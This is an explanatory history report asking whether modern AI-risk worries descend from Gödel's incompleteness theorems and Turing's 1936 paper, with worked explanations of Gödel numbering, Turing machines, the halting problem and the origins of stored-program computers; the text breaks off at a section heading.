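# Do modern worries about AI descend from Gödel's and Turing's results in mathematical logic?

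## What is the claimed line of descent, and what would show that it is real?

Mathematical logic is the branch of mathematics that studies proof itself. Its two most famous results came from the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel (1906–1978) and the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). In 1931 Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which set a limit on what any one system of axioms can prove. In 1936 Turing wrote a paper on what a machine can and cannot calculate, years before engineers built general-purpose electronic computers. A popular account traces both artificial intelligence (AI) and the fear of it to these two papers. In this report, "AI risk concerns" means the fear that machines may match human thought, surpass it, pursue goals people did not intend, and prove impossible to check or stop.

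Told in full, the account has seven steps, each of which supposedly brings about the next:

1. Around 1900 Bertrand Russell and others found contradictions in set theory, the theory of collections on which mathematicians hoped to build everything else. Russell's example was the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself exactly if it does not.
2. David Hilbert responded in the 1920s with a programme: write mathematics as a formal system (a fixed list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them), then prove that no contradiction can ever come out of it.
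3. Gödel proved incompleteness: any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, whose theorems a machine can list, leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable.
4. Turing took up Hilbert's decision problem, which asks whether a mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of first-order logic (the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether it is provable. He showed that none can. On the way he described a universal machine, a single machine that can imitate any other when given its description as input.
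5. In the 1940s engineers built electronic computers that hold their programs in memory, as the universal machine does.
6. From the 1950s researchers programmed computers to do what had seemed to need a mind, such as proving theorems and playing chess, and later to learn from examples.
7. People came to fear that such machines would escape human control.

The account is persuasive largely because of Turing's step. To prove that a method exists, it is enough to produce one, but to prove that none exists, Turing first had to define exactly what counts as a method, which he did with his machine. So a question about proof did lead to an exact concept of a general-purpose computer, and readers who have followed the story that far are inclined to accept the rest.

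### Who tells it, and how far they go

The American logician Martin Davis argued for the steps leading up to the computer in his book *The Universal Computer* (2000). Johnson (2002), a review also titled *The Universal Computer*, summarizes the thesis that histories listing only engineers tell half the story, because the engineers built a universal Turing machine and the revolutionary part was the idea of one. Davis starts with Leibniz, who hoped in the seventeenth century to turn reasoning into calculation, and goes on through the logicians Boole and Frege to Cantor, Hilbert, Gödel and Turing. Gödel's place in this line is looser than the popular version suggests. Johnson calls him "something of a detour", since Turing answered the decision problem; Turing drew on techniques, including a style of argument from Cantor and a way of coding statements as numbers that resembled Gödel's. Times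 Higher Education's *A digital drama of logical and tragic lives* (2001) pointed out that the story was already familiar. A blurb on Monoskop's *Martin Davis* page calls the logic essential to the advent of "thinking machines", but the chapter list on Routledge's *The Universal Computer* page ends with the first universal computers and "Beyond Leibniz's Dream", and none of the titles suggests a chapter on danger.

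George Dyson, a historian of technology, traces the line as far as AI and deliberately stops there. In an interview with Ash about his book *Turing's Cathedral*, published in *The best books on The Origins of Computing* (2012), he said that we owe the concept of the modern computer to Turing's 1936 paper, and that the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann built his own machine "explicitly following Alan Turing's blueprint". He qualified this account, calling it his "version of the mythology" and the 1936 paper a conception rather than a birth, and he said that books like his give up some technical accuracy for the sake of a story. The interview names Leibniz and Turing as the prophets of computing, while Prospect's *The creator* reports the book's two prophets as Leibniz and von Neumann. Dyson had no doubt that Turing was right about AI. The Dish's *The Digital Cathedrals Of Our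 Time* (2012) reproduces his account of an early visit to Google, where he realised that the staff were building a very large distributed AI, much as Turing had predicted. But he told Ash that he did not subscribe to "the Terminator scenario", in which computers become self-aware and enslave people.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, makes the boldest claim for Gödel. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, argues that AI's beginnings should be dated to 1931, because Gödel's paper of that year laid the foundations of theoretical computer science and introduced essential concepts of AI theory. He treats Turing's machine as a reformulation of what Gödel and the American logician Alonzo Church had already shown. *The New AI*, an earlier paper of his, also puts the roots of the field in the 1930s. In a lecture, Serious Science's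 *Gödel Machine*, he gives as his reasons that Gödel invented a universal code that represents both data (axioms and theorems) and the operations on them as whole numbers, and that much AI research from the 1940s to the 1970s consisted of theorem proving and rule-based deduction.

This is a good case for Gödel as a founder of the theory, but a much weaker one for Gödel as the origin of AI, as Schmidhuber's own pages show. He also credits Konrad Zuse, who built working program-controlled computers between 1935 and 1941 using binary arithmetic from Leibniz, and he discusses probability theory, artificial evolution and the neural networks of the 1940s. He attributes much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s to hardware that became roughly a thousand times faster per euro each decade. None of this came from Gödel's paper. Schmidhuber also has a stake in the matter, because he named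 his own design for a self-improving program the Gödel machine. In the Serious Science lecture he presents it as a formal version of the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off rapid further improvement. This is close to the subject of AI risk, and he asks what would stop a later self-change from being destructive. He answers that the design prevents this, since the machine must first prove that a change is useful by its current measure of success.

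Recent papers on AI and mathematics often open with a short version of this history. Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, calls the incompleteness theorems the "seed" of computability theory, which led to the mechanisation of much "intelligent work". *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) more cautiously presents the history as context on which its later sections do not explicitly depend, and adds that Turing's machine was never a design for an electronic computer.

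None of these people argues from logic to fear. Those who do tend to leave out the machine and argue directly from the theorem to a limit on control. BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Debt to the Mathematician Gödel* (2019) starts with Hilbert's lecture of 1900. It takes Gödel to have proved that a program cannot be both consistent and complete, and concludes that something outside the program, for now a human being, must check that it meets its objective. The article then describes two Facebook chatbots that drifted out of English and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted praise of Hitler, and raises the question of what such a system would do in charge of a nuclear silo. The argument fails because it changes the meaning of "complete". Gödel called a system complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language, but the article uses the word to mean fit for a purpose,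 and none of the chatbots went wrong because of an unprovable statement of arithmetic.

Other writers have found comfort in the same theorem. One example is the South China Morning Post column *Why computers will never rule*. Moritz (1998), in *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Gödel's theorem gives "a clear solution" to the question of whether robots can threaten the existence of mankind. Keller (2023), in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, uses computability theory to ask how realistic the fear of an AI takeover is. If the same theorem can alarm some readers and reassure others, at least one group is relying on a premise that isn't in the theorem.

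The best-known account that traces the whole line from Gödel to modern AI is a work of fiction, Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023). According to a review in Dispatches, it has three parts, about the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, von Neumann, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are the turning point. They end the young von Neumann's hope of resting mathematics on axioms that nobody could dispute, and he turns to bombs and computers. In a passage quoted in Falltide's *Beyond the Limits of Human Reason*, Labatut's version of the physicist Eugene Wigner says of von Neumann, "From Gödel onward, I was always afraid of him". Near death, von Neumann becomes obsessed with machine minds. The book then jumps to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one. Simon (2023), in *Nightmares of Reason*, reads the book as an allegory of logic pushed until it brings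 on an apocalypse, and calls AlphaGo one of von Neumann's "AI children".

This account links Gödel to AI through a change in one man's personality, and the witness to that change is a character in the story. Simon's review also begins with the Brazen Head, a talking metal head that legend attributed to the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon. This is a little awkward for the thesis, because people imagined and dreaded artificial minds long before the crisis in the foundations of mathematics.

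### The historians' reply

Historians of science have objected less to Labatut's facts than to the story he makes of them. Steingart, in *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*, her 2024 review for the British Journal for the History of Science, credits him with careful research and a gift for explaining hard theory. But she objects that his von Neumann "exists beyond time and place", a lone genius whose colleagues are there to admire him, when historians have spent decades showing how scientists depend on one another and on their circumstances. She also doubts the crisis of faith that Gödel sets off in the book, because it requires a sharp line between reason and belief that historians have already challenged. The New York Review of Books' *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (2025) identifies the tale of the genius who suffers for his insight as the organising principle of Labatut's books.

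The most important phrase for the lineage in Steingart's review is one she does not dwell on, that the novel presents machine learning as "the culmination or latest incarnation" of the problem that occupied von Neumann before he died. Historians call this way of writing Whig history, which treats the past as progress toward the present and values earlier people by how far they advanced it. In *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Josh Trapani describes the related idea of presentism as interpreting past events through modern values and concepts, and admits that he found it hard to read *The MANIAC* in any other way. He leaves open whether Gödel led von Neumann to give up the search for perfect order or to see machine intelligence as a way to reach it. For the real von Neumann's worries, Trapani points to the 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?",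 in which von Neumann discussed how hard it is to separate the useful from the dangerous in the same technology. The essay is evidence that von Neumann worried, but showing that Gödel was the reason would take other evidence.

The charge is partly about selection. Someone who traces today's AI backwards will find a predecessor at every step, because everything has predecessors. But this way of telling the history hides the fact that each step had several, and that most of what came out of Hilbert's programme had nothing to do with thinking machines. A backward reading can still be sound. Johnson says that the history of the universal machine is "most clearly read backwards", from Turing to the tools he used, and anyone can check this against Turing's paper. A backward reading goes wrong when it implies that earlier work was aimed at later results, for example that Hilbert was working towards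 AlphaGo.

### Four premises

"AI risk" is also too large a thing to have a single ancestor. The worry rests on four premises:

- machines can match human thought;
- they can surpass it, perhaps by improving themselves;
- their ends may differ from ours;
- people may be unable to check or stop them.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. Dyson accepts true artificial intelligence and the whole story leading to it, but he is not afraid that it will enslave anyone, so the chain from Turing to the computer to AI cannot by itself produce the fear. The premises also differ in how they might connect to logic. The universal machine has an obvious bearing on whether machines can match thought, and results about what no program can decide might bear on whether people can check those machines. The premise about differing ends is harder to connect, because neither the 1931 paper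 nor the 1936 paper concerns a machine that pursues anything.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) treats the history of AI separately from the theorems, unlike the popular story. The paper relies on Gödel and Turing for its own results about safety, but it traces the idea that machines might match or surpass people to Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and to the AI researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky in the following years. It discusses the theorems in another paragraph, on the limits of proof and program verification. Turing wrote both the 1936 and the 1950 papers, but that does not settle whether the later one depended on the earlier.

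### Kinds of link, and the evidence for each

"Descends from" can mean several things, and Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection offers a compact example of most of them.

Transmission is influence shown by teaching, citation, correspondence or collaboration. As a student, Darwin read William Paley, who argued that the fitness of living things for their surroundings proved a divine designer, and he later recalled that the book had delighted him. This influence is documented, but natural selection does not need Paley's conclusion. Evidence for transmission comes from dated documents such as letters, lecture lists, footnotes and notebooks, which must be from before the later idea took shape. Showing that two people lived in the same town is not enough.

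Conceptual dependence means that a later argument needs an earlier result as a premise, whether or not the later writer read the earlier one. For example, the modern mathematical theory of selection needs the finding that heredity comes in discrete units. Gregor Mendel published that finding in 1866, but almost nobody noticed, and in 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each claimed to have reached it before reading him. The theory would need the finding even if nobody had ever read Mendel's paper. Because archives can't settle whether an argument needs a premise, one has to write out the argument, remove the premise, and see whether the conclusion still follows or whether a weaker, more ordinary premise would support it.

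In a direct lineage, each thinker demonstrably took the idea from the one before, and the later idea needed the earlier one. The link from Malthus to Darwin meets both conditions. Darwin said that he got the idea of the struggle for existence from reading Thomas Malthus on population in 1838, and his argument needs the premise that more creatures are born than can survive. The popular story about AI has seven steps connected by six links, and the claim of direct descent fails if any link fails either condition.

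Later borrowing means applying an old theorem to a worry that already existed without it. Darwin's theory was borrowed in a similar way to support a political worry. Herbert Spencer argued against state aid to the poor in 1851, eight years before *On the Origin of Species*, and people who shared his politics later cited natural selection in support. The main test is dates, along with the reasons given by the first people to voice the worry. A recent candidate is *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies Gödel's theorem and a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice on the limits of analysing programs to the question of whether anyone can verify that an AI will pursue the ends its makers intend. The paper's argument depends on both theorems, but the worry behind it could be held without either. Borrowing is not a fault in itself, and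 a borrowed theorem may prove exactly what the borrower wants.

A mere analogy is weaker than any of these. A manager who says that companies evolve has usually not shown that they inherit anything. Similarly, comparing a chatbot's misbehaviour to incompleteness is only an analogy until the writer names the formal system and the statement it cannot prove.

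## What did Gödel and Turing prove, and how did one result lead to the other?

Gödel and Turing both answered questions that David Hilbert had posed. Hilbert wanted to defend set theory. Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in it, and the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected much of the reasoning it relied on.

### Hilbert's three demands

Early set theory let mathematicians define a set by any condition, so Russell could form the contradictory set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

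One contradiction makes a whole system useless, because the usual rules of logic let anyone derive any statement from it. Suppose a system proves both P and not-P. P implies "P or 0 = 1". But not-P rules out the first half, which leaves 0 = 1.

According to Glasman's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), the paradox became public in 1902. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory that blocked the known contradictions. Because others might still turn up, he considered a proof of consistency essential.

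Brouwer's objection did not depend on the paradoxes. He held that a mathematical object exists only if somebody can construct it, so he would not assume that every statement about an infinite collection is either true or false. For example, Hilbert thought that a hundred sevens in a row either occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π or don't, but Brouwer thought that nobody was entitled to assert even this without finding the sevens or proving that they could not occur.

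Hilbert refused to give up such reasoning and in the 1920s worked out a defence of it. A proof is a finite string of symbols, even if it is about infinite sets. He therefore proposed to treat the proofs of his formal system as strings, and to prove the system consistent using only simple finite reasoning of a kind Brouwer accepted. Brouwer replied in 1927 that Hilbert had secured nothing without such a proof. According to Glasman, Hilbert soon had his opponents removed from the board of Germany's leading mathematical journal, and believed that a consistency proof for arithmetic was nearly finished.

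In *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's main papers, Copeland (2004) writes that Hilbert and his followers demanded that their formal system be complete, consistent and decidable. A system is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language, and decidable if a mechanical procedure can tell which statements it proves.

In 1928 Hilbert called the search for such a procedure the main problem of mathematical logic. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* identifies a narrower relative of it in the tenth problem on Hilbert's list of 1900, which concerned whether equations have solutions in whole numbers. Some mathematicians hoped that no such procedure existed. John von Neumann, then one of Hilbert's own followers, wrote in 1927 that if there were one, mathematics as people knew it would cease to exist, because a mechanical rule could replace it. The Cambridge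 mathematician G. H. Hardy made the same point in a lecture in 1928. So mathematicians were already discussing whether a mechanical process might make them redundant before Gödel or Turing had published anything on the subject. Gödel's and Turing's work eventually counted against this possibility, at least in the form von Neumann and Hardy had in mind.

### Gödel's proof

In September 1930 Hilbert insisted in a speech in Königsberg that mathematics contains no unanswerable questions. The day before, in the same city, the 24-year-old Gödel had announced that arithmetic contains statements that a given formal system cannot settle. His paper, published in 1931, dealt with the system of *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume work in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

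The first step of the proof is to code formulas as numbers. Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman, in their popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958), use a code slightly different from Gödel's own. (This Newman is not the Max Newman who taught Turing.) They assign a number to each symbol, for example 1 to "~" (not), 5 to "=" and 6 to "0". To code a formula, write down the prime numbers in order, raise each one to the number of the symbol in that position, and multiply the results. The formula "0=0" has three symbols, with the numbers 6, 5 and 6, so its code is

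2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 64 × 243 × 15,625 = 243,000,000.

Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can factorise 243,000,000 and get "0=0" back. The same method turns a proof, which is a list of formulas, into a single number by multiplying 2 raised to the code of the first formula, 3 raised to the code of the second, and so on. These numbers are enormous, but Gödel never had to calculate them.

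Next, he turned facts about formulas into facts about numbers. In this code, a formula begins with "~" exactly if its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4. Similarly, "0=0" begins with "0", so its number, 243,000,000, is divisible by 64 but not by 128. Gödel needed to express a much more complicated fact, that a certain list of formulas is a proof of a certain formula. Checking a proof means checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Because this check is routine, Gödel could show, through a series of 45 definitions, that an arithmetical formula expresses it. Call the formula Proof(x, z), meaning that x is the code of a proof of the formula with code z. Whenever x is the code of such a proof, the system proves Proof(x, z), and whenever it is not, the system proves the negation. A formula with code z is provable if Proof(x, z) holds for some x.

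He now needed a formula about its own code number. He couldn't simply write the number into the formula, because the code of a formula is always larger than any number written out inside it. Instead he described the number indirectly. Let sub(y) be the code of the formula that results when one takes the formula with code y and replaces its variable by the number y. Now consider this formula:

There is no x such that Proof(x, sub(y)).

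It has a code number, n. Replace the variable y by n, and the result is a sentence, usually called G:

There is no x such that Proof(x, sub(n)).

By definition, sub(n) is the code of the formula we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with n. We made G this way, so sub(n) is the code of G. Therefore G is true exactly if the system has no proof of G.

Suppose the system proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and since the system can check proofs, it also proves that such a number exists. That statement is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means G is true.

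Suppose instead that the system proves the negation of G, that is, it proves that some number codes a proof of G. If the system is consistent, no number codes such a proof, and the system can prove this for each number individually. It would then prove that some number has a certain property while also proving of each number that it lacks that property. Gödel excluded this by assuming omega-consistency, a condition stronger than consistency. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser used a slightly more complicated sentence to show that ordinary consistency is enough.

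The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, applies to systems that are consistent, contain enough arithmetic, and have theorems that a machine can list. Each condition is necessary:

- An inconsistent system proves everything, so it is complete, but worthless.
- A system with addition but no multiplication can be complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929.
- A system that has every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom is consistent and complete, but no machine can list its theorems.

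The second incompleteness theorem applies to systems that are also strong enough to carry out the reasoning of the first, as the usual axioms of arithmetic are. Such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The reason is that the argument above ("if the system is consistent, then it does not prove G") is itself a piece of arithmetic once one has coded it, so the system can prove that its consistency implies G. If it could also prove its consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible. (Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955 that AI safety researchers later took up.)

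Glasman concludes that Hilbert was wrong and that there are things mathematicians cannot know "within a formal system". That qualification matters because anyone who believes the system is consistent can add G as a new axiom. The larger system then proves G at once, although it has an unprovable sentence of its own. Gödel therefore did not find a question that no one can ever answer. He also did not show that arithmetic can never be proved consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936, using a form of reasoning that goes beyond the usual axioms of arithmetic.

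Most mathematicians carried on as before. Set theory remained the standard foundation even though Hilbert's defence of it had failed. Glasman argues that Gödel's theorems marked the end of a period of crisis rather than a new beginning, whereas in the popular story the crisis leads to something more dramatic.

### Turing's machine

Gödel had ruled out completeness, but the decision problem was still open, because a system can be incomplete and still decidable. The simplest example is propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" with letters standing for statements. It proves neither P nor not-P, but anyone can decide whether a formula is provable by working through a table of the possible cases. So after 1931 there might still have been a procedure that sorted all statements into the provable, the refutable and those that are neither.

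In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (the German name for the decision problem), Turing (1936) approached this through numbers whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". To define these means, he considered what a person does when calculating. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by following instructions. In Turing's analysis, which Copeland reprints, the clerk writes symbols in squares on paper, and it makes no difference if the paper is one long strip. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. For similar reasons the clerk has only finitely many relevant "states of mind", and can look at only a limited number of squares at a time. What the clerk does next depends only on the current state and the symbols in view.

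Turing then described a machine that does the same work. It has an endless tape divided into squares, it scans one square at a time, and it is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it can print or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change its state. A table fixes its behaviour completely. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each:

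| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | move right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, move right | d |
| d | blank | move right | a |

Turing turned such tables into numbers, as Gödel had done with formulas. The first line of this table becomes 3133253117. The 31 stands for the first state, 3 for a blank, 32 for the symbol 0, 5 for a move to the right, and 311 for the second state, and 7 marks the end of the instruction. The whole machine becomes a 47-digit number.

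A description of a machine is a string of symbols, so another machine can read it. Turing designed a universal machine that does this. Given a description of any machine M on its tape, it keeps a record of M's state and tape, looks up the instruction that applies, writes down the result, and repeats. It prints the same digits as M.

The limits come from an argument that Georg Cantor had used in the nineteenth century to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Imagine a list of all the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that Turing's machines can print. Such a list exists, since each machine has a number and one can put them in order. Suppose that it begins like this:

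01100…
01011…
11010…

The diagonal consists of the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, the third digit of the third and so on, so it begins 0, 1, 0. Changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 gives a new sequence that begins 1, 0, 1 and continues forever. It differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no machine prints it.

The last paragraph reads like a set of instructions for producing the sequence, but no machine can follow them. To draw up the list, one has to determine which machines go on printing digits for ever and which get stuck, and Turing proved that no machine can do this in every case. Suppose that one could. Then we could build a machine H to go through all the machine numbers in order, pick out those of machines that print for ever, and copy the diagonal digits. H would itself print for ever, so it would eventually reach its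 own number. To work out its next digit, it would then need to have that digit already. It would get stuck there, which contradicts the assumption that it prints for ever.

From this Turing derived that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine M, a formula of first-order logic that describes M's table and amounts to "at some point M prints 0", and he proved that the formula is provable if and only if M prints 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore also decide which machines print 0. No machine can do that, so no machine can solve the decision problem.

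### The halting problem

Textbooks today usually give a shorter proof about a slightly different question, whether a program ever stops. Suppose that a program H solves this halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H outputs the correct answer, either "stops" or "runs for ever", after a finite number of steps.

With H available, a programmer could easily write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to determine whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

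If D stops when run on its own text, then H must have output "runs for ever", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, then H must have output "stops", which is also wrong. Both cases contradict the assumption that H is always right. H is the only part of D whose existence was in doubt, so there is no such program as H.

Turing did not put it this way. Copeland points out that, strictly speaking, the 1936 paper neither states nor proves the halting theorem, and that the name seems to come from Martin Davis, who thought he had first used it in lectures in 1952 and who put it in a book in 1958. The theorem excludes a single program that is right about all programs and inputs. People can still prove that a particular program stops, or that it doesn't, and do so every day. (Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to a very wide class of questions about what programs do.)

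Incompleteness follows from the halting theorem in a few lines. Suppose that a formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, that its language can express "program p stops on input x", and that it is complete. A machine could then solve the halting problem by listing all the system's proofs, shortest first, until it reached a proof that p stops on x or a proof that it does not. It would eventually reach one because the system is complete, and the proof's conclusion would be true because the system is sound. But no program can solve the halting problem, so no formal system has all three properties.

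This proof is much easier than Gödel's, but it assumes soundness, which is a stronger condition than consistency. It also shows that some of the statements a system cannot settle are true ones of the form "this program never stops", because if a program does stop, a system with basic arithmetic can prove it by retracing the steps of the run.

### From Gödel to Turing

Turing knew Gödel's theorem before he wrote his paper, and there is good evidence that he learned it from Max Newman's Cambridge course on the foundations of mathematics, which he attended in 1935. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges reports that the course ended with the theorem. Newman was a topologist who had heard Hilbert lecture at Bologna in 1928. Szabo, in *Max Newman's Influence on Turing's Early Work*, attributes Turing's interest in the decision problem to Newman's lectures and uses a student's notes on the 1934 course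 to work out what Turing would have learned.

Newman may also have given Turing the idea of a machine. In an interview some forty years later, which Copeland quotes, Newman recalled explaining that a constructive process is a purely mechanical one, and added that he "may even have said, a machine can do it". That memory is tentative, and the evidence for Gödel's influence is better because it is in Turing's paper. Turing cites Gödel's 1931 article in a footnote on the second page and later uses the phrase "Gödel representation" for the number of a formula, so he knew the coding method as well as the theorem.

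This shows that Gödel's ideas reached Turing, but not that Turing's result depended on them conceptually. Early in the paper, Turing calls his conclusions "superficially similar" to Gödel's, and he opens the section on the decision problem by saying that what he will prove is "quite different from the well-known results of Gödel". He explains that Gödel had found statements that a system can neither prove nor refute, whereas he would show that no general method can tell whether a given formula is provable. He adds that if Gödel had instead proved that every statement was either provable or refutable, this would have solved the decision problem immediately, because a machine could list the theorems until it reached the statement or its negation. Copeland notes that Hilbert's circle seems to have missed this. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, had written that completeness demands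 less than decidability.

Every proof in Turing's paper still works without Gödel's theorem. Turing needed Hilbert's question, Cantor's diagonal argument and a way of coding instructions as symbols. Gödel had shown him how powerful such coding could be, and had ruled out the one easy route to a positive answer to Hilbert's question. But of the implications between their results, the easy one to prove is from Turing's to a version of Gödel's. Gödel's influence on Turing is well documented, but this step of the popular story lacks the logical dependence that direct descent requires.

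Alonzo Church settled the decision problem slightly earlier than Turing, by another route. He had developed the lambda calculus, a notation for calculating the values of functions by repeated substitution, and he proposed that it can define exactly the functions that can be calculated by a definite method. In a lecture in April 1935 he presented a problem about whole numbers that no such method can solve, and in the spring of 1936 he published his answer to the decision problem. His article reached Cambridge just as Turing was finishing his own. Turing wrote to his mother that Church was "doing the same things in a different way", and that he and Newman had decided his method was different enough to justify publishing his paper too. In August he added an appendix proving that his definition and Church's cover the same functions.

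Emil Post, who taught in New York, published a third account in 1936. He described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking them or erasing marks according to a list of instructions. This is very similar to Turing's machine, although Post had not seen Turing's paper. In the early 1920s Post had also worked out much of what Gödel and Church would later prove, but he did not publish it at the time. Mathematicians would probably have had both the incompleteness theorem and the answer to the decision problem by the 1940s without any one of Gödel, Church or Turing, because Hilbert had posed the questions so clearly that several people were bound to work on them.

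Church's connection with Gödel was in some ways closer than Turing's. In the spring of 1934, Gödel lectured at Princeton, where Church taught. According to the University of Helsinki's *Computability Course Lecture 1*, Gödel wanted to make incompleteness depend less on the details of particular systems, and defined a formal system as symbols and "mechanical rules relating to them". But he had no exact definition of "mechanical" that he trusted. He told Church that the lambda calculus was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" as a definition of what people can calculate. Turing's machine convinced him, apparently because Turing had started from what a person does when calculating.

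In a 1964 postscript, which Copeland quotes, Gödel wrote that Turing's work had made possible a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system, as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. He said he needed this definition to prove incompleteness rigorously for every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic. His 1931 paper had covered *Principia Mathematica* and related systems. The general theorem that people usually quote, about any system whose theorems a machine can list, therefore depends on Turing's work of 1936, although the popular story has Gödel's theorem giving rise to Turing's machine.

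### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing's proof was about his machines, but Hilbert had asked about every mechanical procedure. The Church–Turing thesis connects the two by stating that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by a definite step-by-step method. Copeland defines such a method as a finite number of instructions that a person with pencil and paper could carry out, given enough time, without insight or ingenuity, and that always give the right result if the person makes no mistakes.

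Nobody can prove the thesis, because it equates an everyday idea with an exact one. Turing admitted that all arguments for it were fundamentally appeals to intuition. Still, the evidence is strong. Church, Turing and Post started from quite different places and arrived at the same class of functions, as did Gödel with the definition he gave in his 1934 lectures. Logicians have since found no generally accepted counterexample.

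People often state the thesis in stronger forms that do not follow from it. It does not imply that a computer can do anything that someone can define precisely, and the halting problem is a precisely defined task that no computer can do. It also does not rule out a physical device that might do what no Turing machine can. Most importantly for the question of AI, it does not imply that the human mind is a Turing machine, or that a computer could imitate everything a mind does, because the person in Turing's analysis is a clerk who is forbidden to use any insight.

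The phrase "state of mind" in the 1936 paper can be misleading. Turing went on to show that he could do without it. He imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting and then goes away, leaving a note that explains how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, so for Turing's purposes a state of mind is a line in a list of instructions.

The thesis supports the possibility of a thinking machine only with the further premise that a step-by-step method can reproduce thinking, or at least the useful part of it. Neither Gödel's 1931 paper nor Turing's 1936 paper argues for this premise. Copeland, in *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers*, describes a 1939 lecture in which Gödel explained Turing's result with an imaginary typewriter. The user types a formula and turns a crank, and a bell rings if the formula is provable. Turing had shown that no one can build such a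 machine. Gödel then added his own conclusion about the human mind, which was not part of what Turing had proved. The theorems concern which formulas follow from which axioms and which questions a fixed procedure can answer. They do not mention intelligence or give any reason to think that a machine would be dangerous.

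## Did mathematical logic produce the computer and today's AI?

In 1945 J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were finishing ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania. Its operators had to re-route cables and set switches for each new problem, which could take three weeks. Eckert, Mauchly and John von Neumann were already planning a successor, EDVAC. It would hold its instructions in an electronic memory together with the data, so operators could give it a new job just by loading a new program. Von Neumann wrote up the plan as "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC".

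According to *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Haigh, 2014), historians agree that this document inspired the first wave of modern computers in the late 1940s but disagree about whether its central idea came from Turing's 1936 paper.

### The case for Turing

Martin Davis and Jack Copeland believe that it did. In *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, Copeland and Sommaruga (2015) trace modern computing to two ideas, a universal machine and a program stored in memory in the same form as data. Turing's machine of 1936 has both, since it imitates other machines by reading their descriptions from the same tape that holds its data. Copeland made the argument for general readers in *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost), writing that Turing invented the principles of the computer "almost by accident" and that von Neumann explained how to put them into electronic form.

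Von Neumann is the best witness for this view. In November 1946 he wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that Turing's "great positive contribution" was to show that "one, definite mechanism can be 'universal'". In 1948 he lectured on a general theory of automata that built on Turing's machine, and in 1949 he told another audience that a single machine with suitable instructions can do "anything that can be done by automata at all". His colleague Stanley Frankel recalled that von Neumann "firmly emphasized" that the fundamental conception was Turing's. Julian Bigelow, chief engineer of the computer von Neumann later built at Princeton, called Turing's machine "the germinal idea" and remembered that von Neumann had given his engineers Turing's paper to read.

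The letter and the lectures credit Turing with proving that a universal machine exists, but they do not claim that EDVAC's design came from that theorem. Frankel and Bigelow come closer to claiming this, but they were speaking in the early 1970s, about 25 years later.

The evidence is much better for Turing's own computer. In 1945 John Womersley of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who had read the 1936 paper soon after it appeared, recruited Turing to design a machine called the ACE. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that digital computers "are in fact practical versions of the universal machine". Copeland and Sommaruga also cite a surviving part of an early draft of his design, in which he explained why he could not just build the 1936 machine. That machine keeps everything on one long tape, so if it has stored a million symbols, it may have to pass a million squares to reach the one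 it needs. If each place in memory has a number instead, 20 binary digits are enough to identify any one of a million places.

Turing therefore saw the ACE as a descendant of his universal machine. But he designed it after reading the EDVAC report, as Haigh points out, and later manufacturers mostly followed von Neumann's layout rather than Turing's.

### What the EDVAC report added

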